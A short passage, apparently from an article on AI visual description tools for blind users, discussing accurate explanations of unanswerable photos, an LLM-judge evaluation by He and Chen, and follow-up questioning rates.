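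The reason has to be accurate, because someone who tilts the carton when the real problem is blur wastes the effort. He and Chen use an LLM judge to check whether a response names the visual evidence that is actually missing. Users of these systems already routinely ask follow-up questions. In *Say It My Way*, participants asked for more in about 40% of the interactions that began with a default description. None of the studies cited here tested whether advice on retaking a photograph helps blind users get the answer they need.
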